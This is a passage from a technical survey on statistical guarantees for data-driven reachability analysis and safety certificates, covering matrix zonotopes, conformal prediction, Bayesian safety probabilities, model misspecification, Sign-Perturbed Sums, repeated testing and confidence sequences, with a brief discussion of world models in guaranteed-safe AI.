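where A and B are unknown and the noise w always lies in a known zonotope. Let D contain the recorded states and inputs, X₊ the states one step later, and W the unknown noise. Then X₊ = [A B]·D + W. If the rows of D are linearly independent, multiplying by its pseudoinverse D⁺ gives

[A B] = (X₊ − W)·D⁺.

Letting W take every value that the noise bound permits gives a set of matrices called a matrix zonotope. If the bound is correct, this set must contain the true A and B. It is an outer approximation of the set-membership region, because some permitted values of W are inconsistent with the data.

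At each step, Alanwar and colleagues compute the next reachable set by multiplying the current set of states and inputs by the whole matrix zonotope and adding the noise set. This is safe, but because A and B can differ between steps, the result also covers systems whose parameters change over time and is larger than necessary.

They tested the method on a system with five state variables, using three recorded trajectories of ten steps each. The reachable sets enclosed the true ones and took about 0.008 seconds to compute. A version that excludes the inconsistent noise values gave smaller sets but took about 12 seconds.

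For comparison, they fitted a model with N4SID, a standard identification algorithm, and used a region of two standard deviations around it. The reachable sets computed from this region were considerably larger, even though such a region has no finite-sample guarantee. They also tried reachset conformance, which enlarges a model until it reproduces the recorded behaviour, but this method could not guarantee that the sets would contain unseen measurements.

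The method extends to polynomial systems whose possible terms are known, since these are linear in their parameters. For other nonlinear systems, Alanwar and colleagues assume a known limit L on how fast the dynamics can change and require every relevant point to lie within a distance δ of a data point.

Their algorithm allows for an error of Lδ/2 between data points, but under these assumptions the dynamics can change by up to Lδ. For instance, a function can rise by almost Lδ and fall back between two points that are 2δ apart. A guarantee therefore requires an allowance of at least Lδ. The suggested estimate of L, the steepest slope between data points, can also be too low.

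Other controller-design methods similarly use different parameter sets, such as Dean and colleagues' bootstrap balls and Brändle and colleagues' sets for sub-Gaussian noise. *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* (2026) also covers a linear system with unknown A and B. Its method builds a high-confidence set of models from the data, then uses that set to compute reachable sets that contain the state with high probability. The method assumes prior information about the disturbances and the parameters, so its guarantee depends on that information being correct.

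### Calibrating prediction errors instead of parameters

*Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) fits a model by least squares, then uses conformal prediction to measure how far real trajectories depart from the model's predictions. This method needs neither a noise bound nor a set that contains θ*.

Suppose the analyst holds back 99 trajectories and computes the prediction error for each. If a new trajectory comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It is therefore no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99 errors with probability at least 90%. The verifier enlarges the predicted states by that 90th smallest error.

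That 90% is an average over possible sets of held-out trajectories, so a particular set could give lower coverage. To be at least 95% confident that the particular set in use gives 90% coverage, the analyst needs the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* uses this stronger, two-level kind of guarantee. *From Global to Local* (2026) also gives a two-level guarantee, using sampled trajectories to bound how far the system's trajectories can deviate under a learned controller.

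In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) compute conformal intervals for the unknown dynamics at each time step. They then use reachability analysis to check safety within these intervals, and train controllers so that the guarantee holds for longer.

The analyst can also divide the permitted probability of error unevenly. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) divides the state space into regions and assigns a different confidence level to each. It uses lower confidence where errors are large, which keeps the reachable sets small, and higher confidence where errors are small. As with Calinescu and colleagues' intervals, choosing the levels from the same data used to set the error bounds can invalidate the guarantee, unless the proof accounts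 for the choice.

Like Lützow and colleagues' bounds, conformal guarantees do not require a true θ*. But a conformal guarantee applies to new trajectories from the same distribution as the held-out ones, and each new trajectory has its own chance of failure. A certificate based on a confidence region covers every combination of initial state and input in the sets the verifier checked.

### Integrating a posterior over the safe parameters

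Haesaert, Van den Hof and Abate (2015), in *Data-driven and Model-based Verification*, reverse the usual order by first using reachability analysis to find the set of all parameter values for which the system is safe, then calculating the probability that θ lies in this set. Calculating this probability requires a prior distribution, which describes what the analyst believes about θ before seeing the data. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give a posterior distribution.

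Their example has two unknown parameters and is linear in both. The system is safe if its output stays between −0.5 and 0.5 for five steps whenever the inputs lie between −0.2 and 0.2. Under a uniform prior over the square from −10 to 10, the probability of safety is 1.65%, because the safe parameters form a small polygon near the centre. After 200 simulated measurements with Gaussian noise of known variance, the probability rises to 77.9%.

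Haesaert and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times for each of six true parameter values. The table also gives the largest output each system can produce within five steps, calculated from their model's equations:

| True parameters | Largest possible output | Average posterior probability of safety |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.30 | 73.0% |
| (−1, 0) | 0.30 | 70.5% |
| (1, −1) | 0.48 | 49.1% |
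| (−1, 1) | 0.48 | 49.2% |
| (1, 1) | 0.57 | 33.9% |
| (−1, −1) | 0.57 | 34.8% |

The last two systems are unsafe, but 200 measurements were too few to establish this clearly. None of the averages is high enough to justify a certificate at a level such as 95%.

If a verifier issues a certificate whenever the posterior probability of safety is at least 95%, the probability of a false certificate in this example is at most about 5% for every unsafe θ*, because the safe set is convex, the noise is Gaussian and the prior is nearly flat. When θ* is outside a convex safe set, some straight line through θ* has the whole safe set on one side. The posterior probability of safety can reach 95% only if the estimate is on that side and at least about 1.64 standard errors from the line, which happens in about 5% of datasets.

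This argument fails for safe sets that aren't convex. A machine might be safe at every value of one parameter except in a narrow band where it resonates. If the band is only a tenth of a standard error wide, the posterior probability that the parameter lies in it is never more than about 4% under a flat prior. The verifier would then certify every machine, so a machine inside the band would get a false certificate 100% of the time. A verifier that checks all of a valid 95% confidence region would refuse a machine in the band in at least 95% of datasets.

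### Credible sets and confidence regions

A 95% credible set contains 95% of the posterior probability. A verifier can check every θ in such a set, as it would for a confidence region, whereas Haesaert and colleagues' method does not. The two kinds of set sometimes coincide. For example, with a linear model, Gaussian noise of known variance and a flat prior, the usual credible ellipsoid is the classical confidence ellipsoid.

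With an informative prior, coverage depends on where θ* lies. In the decay example, suppose experience with earlier devices gives a Gaussian prior for b with a standard deviation of 0.0065, the same as the standard error from the data. The 95% credible interval is about 29% narrower than the usual confidence interval. If the prior is centred on the true rate of 0.2, the interval covers it in 99.4% of datasets. If the prior is centred three standard errors too high, at about 0.219, coverage falls to 41%. Most of the intervals that miss then lie above the true decay rate, which makes the output at ten seconds look safer than it is.

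A Bayesian could reply that coverage at one unfavorable value isn't the relevant measure. If the prior correctly describes the population of devices, the credible interval contains the true rate for 95% of them on average. The posterior also gives the probability that this device is safe given these data, which coverage does not. If the prior and the model are right, at most 5% of certificates issued at the 95% level will be false in the long run. A 95% confidence region gives no such limit, as the earlier example of 1,000 designs showed.

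A credible set is therefore a good choice when reliable records of similar devices exist. A confidence region is better suited to a new design, or to a regulator who doesn't accept the manufacturer's prior, because its guarantee holds for every θ* the model allows. An engineer can also use a posterior to decide which designs are worth testing and a confidence region for the certificate.

### World models for guaranteed safe AI

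*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes formal verification for AI systems. The approach combines a world model, which describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, with a safety specification and a verifier. The paper argues that testing alone cannot provide enough assurance for the most safety-critical systems.

They want the world model to represent both Bayesian uncertainty, which has probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, which does not. A verifier can handle Knightian uncertainty by checking every model in a set, just as it checks every parameter value in a confidence region. They suggest using a set of models for human behaviour, where a single accurate and understandable model may be impossible. Where feasible, the world model should also over-approximate every future effect relevant to safety.

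Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, where assumptions are only implicit in the training data, to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world. A machine-learned distribution over causal models reaches level 2 if people can test it against models they trust, and level 3 if experts fully audit the models. The levels do not specify the coverage required of a set of models estimated from data.

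To show how model uncertainty affects a guarantee, they consider a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. They conclude that a policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001 and n = 100, this bound is 90.5%. The formula requires the errors to be independent, or the probability of an error to stay at most ε after any run of correct steps. The union bound gives 90% without either condition. An error in a constant parameter affects every step at once, so α is counted only once.

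Their definition of a guarantee also includes estimates of the probability of harm that converge to a valid bound as computing power increases. Extra computation can give a more accurate posterior or a tighter reachable set, but it can't add data. In the decay example, an ellipse with 75% coverage at n = 64 keeps that coverage however precisely the verifier analyses it.

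## What can make a certificate wrong even when the region is valid?

The bound on false certificates fails if the model is wrong, if the engineer keeps building new regions until the verifier succeeds, or if the system changes after the measurements end. Even when the bound holds, a large share of the certificates issued can be false.

### When no parameter value is true

Suppose the real signal in the decay example is 2·exp(−0.2t) + 0.1, which levels off at 0.1 instead of zero, but the analyst still fits a·exp(−bt). No pair (a, b) produces this signal, so there is no θ* for a region to cover.

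In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982), White showed that the estimate still converges to a well-defined limit when the model is wrong, but that the standard Wald and likelihood-ratio tests are invalid. For least squares, the limit is the value θ° whose curve has the smallest average squared distance from the real signal. Here θ° is about a = 2.089 and b = 0.184. Its curve stays within 0.012 of the real signal at all 64 measurement times, about an eighth of the noise's standard deviation. The error is larger at ten seconds, where the curve predicts 0.332 and the real signal is 0.371.

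The 90% ellipse centred on θ° allows outputs up to 0.368. If the safety limit is 0.37, the system is unsafe, but the verifier certifies it in slightly more than half of all datasets. With a correct model, the verifier certified a system just over its limit in 1.6% of datasets. Using four runs instead of one would halve the ellipse's width and raise the rate of false certificates to about 99%, because the region would shrink around the wrong curve. Finite-sample regions have the same weakness, because their proofs assume that the residuals at θ* equal the noise.

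We could redefine coverage as coverage of θ°, as Spokoiny and Zhilova do for their bootstrap. Kirschner, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing*, prove finite-sample coverage of the model distribution closest to the real one, but only if every mixture of the model's distributions also belongs to the model. The decay model doesn't meet this condition. Even with coverage of θ°, a verifier can't conclude anything about the real system from safety at θ° unless someone can bound the difference between the model at θ° and the real system.

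θ° also depends on when the sensor took its measurements. If the analyst used only the first 32 points, the best-fitting curve would predict 0.322 at ten seconds instead of 0.332. Buja makes the same point about straight-line fits, where the distribution of the inputs affects the slope if the true relationship is curved. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) extends this view to general regression models.

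### What the sandwich covariance repairs

The usual covariance formula, s²(ĴᵀĴ)⁻¹, assumes that the noise has the same variance at every point. The sandwich estimator replaces it with

(ĴᵀĴ)⁻¹·(Σ ε_t(θ̂)²·j_t·j_tᵀ)·(ĴᵀĴ)⁻¹,

where j_t is the t-th row of Ĵ, written as a column. For a misspecified nonlinear model, the full version also adds second derivatives to the outer matrices. With independent noise, this gives a trustworthy covariance for large samples even if the variance changes from point to point. But it describes the scatter of θ̂ around θ°, and it leaves the distance between the fitted curve and the real one untouched.

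Using the robust covariance changes almost nothing in the offset example, because the misfit adds only about 0.3% to the sum of squared residuals. *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2012) observes that if a model is nearly correct, the usual standard errors are too, so the robust version is unlikely to help much. The exponential is nearly correct at the measurement times but wrong at ten seconds, and no covariance computed from those measurements can reveal the error at ten seconds.

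### Empty and non-empty regions

Sign-Perturbed Sums (SPS) does not detect a missing term. *Facing undermodelling in Sign-Perturbed-Sums system identification* (Carè, Campi and colleagues, 2021) proves that when the model omits part of the system, the SPS region shrinks "deceivingly" around the limit of the least-squares estimate. Under the paper's definition, the region also always contains the least-squares estimate, so it is never empty.

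UD-SPS, a modified version of SPS, correlates the residuals with a few extra inputs that the model leaves out. If the model is right, the region keeps the exact coverage of SPS. If the model has left out something that the extra inputs can partly explain, the residuals stay correlated with those inputs at every θ. With enough data, the test then rejects every θ and the region becomes empty.

Carè and colleagues simulated a system whose output depends on its last two inputs, and fitted a model that used only the most recent one. With 50 data points, the 80% UD-SPS region was empty in all but 14 of 10,000 datasets. When they fitted the correct model, the region contained the true parameters in 80.1% of datasets.

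An empty region is therefore good evidence of a problem, because it always misses θ* and so occurs in at most a fraction α of datasets when all the assumptions hold. A non-empty region is much weaker evidence that the model is right. In the offset example, even a 5% test designed to find a constant offset would detect it in only about 8% of datasets. In set-membership estimation, a noise bound that is slightly too low can likewise go unnoticed.

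### Noise that isn't quite symmetric

Carè, Csáji and Campi (2016), in *Sign-Perturbed Sums (SPS) with Asymmetric Noise*, study what happens when positive and negative errors of the same size are not equally likely. Their measure of asymmetry, η, is the difference between the two probabilities, so at η = 10% an error is positive 55% of the time. They prove that SPS coverage is at least

(1 + η)⁻ⁿ − q/m.

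For 50 points and a nominal level of 90%, this guarantees 85% coverage at η = 0.1% and nothing at all at η = 10%. The measured loss is far smaller, as their two million simulations at each setting show:

| Asymmetry η | SPS | Robust SPS | LAD-SPS | Asymptotic ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | 96.2% | 90.0% | 88.9% |
| 10% | 89.7% | 96.1% | 89.5% | 88.6% |
| 40% | 85.6% | 94.1% | 82.2% | 83.9% |
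| 60% | 80.2% | 90.9% | 73.4% | 77.9% |

Robust SPS restores the guarantee if the analyst knows an upper limit on η, assumed to be 10% in these runs. It randomly selects an average of about 4.5 of the 50 measurements and tries both signs for each of their residuals. It keeps θ if any combination of signs passes the test. The guarantee does not apply to the last two rows, because the true asymmetry exceeded the assumed limit.

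LAD-SPS uses only the signs of the residuals. The sizes of the errors don't matter, but each error must be equally likely to be positive or negative. LAD-SPS did badly in the table because positive errors were more common there. With skewed noise whose median was zero, its coverage was 90.0% at every noise level, while SPS's coverage fell as low as 84.4%. For a sensor with occasional large errors in one direction, a zero median is often more plausible than full symmetry.

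### Relying on the input instead

The original LSCR guarantee requires a model large enough to contain the true system. Campi and Weyer (2005), in *Global Non-Asymptotic Confidence Sets for General Linear Models*, note that an engineer can still design with a simpler model and use the full model to check how reliable the simpler one is.

Campi, Ko and Weyer later extended LSCR to systems with unmodelled dynamics. According to Carè and colleagues, they did this mainly by requiring the input to be symmetric instead of the noise. If the engineer generates the inputs with random signs, then at the true value of a coefficient, the residual doesn't depend on the sign of the corresponding input. The product of the residual and that input is then as likely to be positive as negative, even if the residual contains effects that the model omits.

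The 2021 undermodelling paper describes an earlier method that can cover some of a system's parameters even when the model's order is too low, if the input has known statistical properties. A verifier would still need a separate bound on the omitted dynamics, because the region covers only the parameters in the model.

### Trying until the verifier succeeds

An engineer who is refused a certificate can collect a new dataset and try again. If ten independent 95% regions each miss θ* with probability 5%, at least one misses with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%. In the decay example, with a correct model and a system just over its limit, ten attempts with the 90% ellipse raise the probability of a false certificate from 1.6% to 15%, above the nominal 10%.

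Adding data to the same record has a similar effect. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, examine programs that sample a system, compute intervals for its transition probabilities, and repeat until the result is precise enough. Many of these programs use the full error allowance in every round, which the paper shows invalidates several published correctness proofs. If sampling never stops, intervals that contain the observed average and shrink at the usual rate will, for some transition probabilities, exclude the true value at some point with probability 1. They found no reliable failure in the actual programs that use Hoeffding's bound, probably because that bound is so conservative, but programs with tighter intervals could fail in practice.

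Redrawing the random signs of a data-perturbation region has the same fault, even though the data don't change. With 19 sign-flipped copies, one draw misses θ* with probability 5%. If x is the probability, given the data, that a single copy falls below the original at θ*, a draw misses with probability x¹⁹. Over repeated datasets x is almost uniform between 0 and 1, so the probability that at least one of K draws misses is about

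1 − ∫₀¹ (1 − x¹⁹)^K dx.

This is 14% for ten draws and 24% for a hundred. It rises more slowly than it would with new datasets because all the draws share the same noise. The pseudocode for UD-SPS draws the signs once, at the start, and uses them for every θ. An engineer should also record the random seed before running the verifier, so that nobody can choose a favourable draw.

### Splitting α

The simplest remedy is to divide α among the attempts. If α is 5% and there are up to ten attempts, each region uses the 99.5% level. With two parameters, this makes a likelihood-ratio region about 33% wider than a 95% region. The attempts don't have to be independent, so they can reuse earlier data or redraw the signs. If the number of attempts is unknown, the first can use α/2, the second α/4, and so on. The tenth region is then about 80% wider than a 95% region.

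### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of regions C₁, C₂, …, one for each sample size, that all contain θ* simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' ellipsoids are one example, and they let the engineer stop at any time. The engineer can also use the intersection of the regions so far, since θ* lies in all of them with at least that probability.

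Emmenegger, Mutný and Krause (2023), in *Likelihood Ratio Confidence Sets for Sequential Decision Making*, build such a sequence by predicting each measurement before it arrives. Let θ̂_{t−1} be an estimate from the first t − 1 measurements. The region after n measurements contains every θ for which

R_n(θ) = Π p(y_t | θ̂_{t−1}) / p(y_t | θ) ≤ 1/α,

where p is the known probability density of a measurement. At θ*, each factor has an expected value of 1 given the past, by the same calculation as in universal inference. The product therefore has no tendency to grow. Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality to a whole sequence, shows that R_n(θ*) ever exceeds 1/α with probability at most α.

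For Gaussian noise with known σ, the condition becomes

Σ ε_t(θ)² ≤ Σ (y_t − f(x_t; θ̂_{t−1}))² + 2σ²·log(1/α).

Kirschner and colleagues prove that this region is also valid for other sub-Gaussian noise and for any nonlinear f. The inputs may depend on earlier outputs, and a poor estimate makes the region larger but not invalid. Instead of using one estimate, the analyst can average the predicted density over many parameter values, weighted for example by a Bayesian posterior. The coverage guarantee holds even if the posterior is only approximate.

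In the decay example, I estimate that the 90% region after 64 points would be a little over twice as wide as the likelihood-ratio region. Much of the extra width comes from the first few predictions, which are based on few points. Emmenegger and colleagues reduce it by giving less weight to measurements that the current estimate is likely to predict badly. The weights don't affect coverage as long as they depend only on earlier data.

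With large samples, an interval that is valid at all times need not be much wider than an ordinary one. For a mean, *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means* (2026) aims for a half-width that approaches σ·√(2·log log n/n). At a million measurements this formula gives 2.3σ/√n, compared with 1.96σ/√n for an ordinary 95% interval. Kueffner and colleagues' new program needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best for the Markov models they studied, thanks to confidence sequences and a more efficient way of using them.

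A confidence sequence is not necessarily valid in finite samples. *Time-Uniform Dependent Central Limit Theory* (2026), for example, develops "asymptotic confidence sequences", which are reliable only after a sufficiently long initial period. *Anytime-valid inference for time series via self-normalization* (2026) calls anytime-valid methods for nonlinear parameters "largely undeveloped" when the measurements depend on one another in ways the model doesn't describe.

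### The share of certificates that are false

Coverage limits the probability that an unsafe system gets a certificate, not the probability that a certified system is unsafe. In the earlier example of 1,000 designs, 900 of them unsafe, up to 45 unsafe designs could get certificates on average with 95% regions. If 45 do, and the verifier also certifies 80 of the 100 safe designs, then 45 of the 125 certificates (36%) are false even though the regions have valid 95% coverage.

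The true share may be much lower, because a system far over its limit is hard to certify by accident. But an engineer who wants a guarantee that at most about 5% of the certificates are false has to lower α to about 0.5%. Even that is enough only if the verifier can still certify 80 safe systems with the larger regions.

Requiring each certified system to pass again on a second dataset works better than repeated attempts because it makes a false certificate less likely. Of the 45 unsafe systems, at most 2.25 on average would pass again, while 64 of the 80 safe ones would if their success rate stayed at 80%. About 3% of the remaining certificates would then be false.

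### Change after fitting

A certificate describes the system that produced the data. If the decay rate falls from 0.2 to below 0.186 as the equipment ages, the output at ten seconds rises above 0.31, and a certificate that was true when the verifier issued it becomes false. Duchi (2021) notes that statistical methods usually assume a fixed population, and that models routinely fail in real systems where this assumption doesn't hold.

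The verifier can account for the drift if given a bound on it. The ellipse centred on the true values permits outputs up to 0.3035, so a limit of 0.31 still holds if b falls by up to about 0.002, or 1%. If b could fall by 0.01, the engineer would need a limit of about 0.336. In a reachability program, the engineer replaces db/dt = 0 with a range of allowed rates of change. This range has to come from knowledge of the equipment, because the data can't establish how fast b will change in the future.

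Confidence sequences assume that θ* is constant over the whole record, so they do not solve the problem of a changing θ*, but they can help detect it. If the regions from early and late measurements do not overlap, either θ* has changed or the sequence is one of the small fraction that miss θ*. Some methods allow quantities to vary over time, but *Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (2026) notes that "some triviality is unavoidable". Without further assumptions, an adaptively chosen sequence can keep the observed distribution away from the true average indefinitely.

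Operating outside the range of the data is risky even if nothing changes, as the offset example showed. In Musavi and colleagues' more extreme counterexample, a term appears only once the state passes 4, so the data contain no trace of it. If the safety limit concerns the output at ten seconds, the engineer should measure it then. The average of 64 independent readings at that time has a standard error of 0.0125 and doesn't depend on the shape of the curve.
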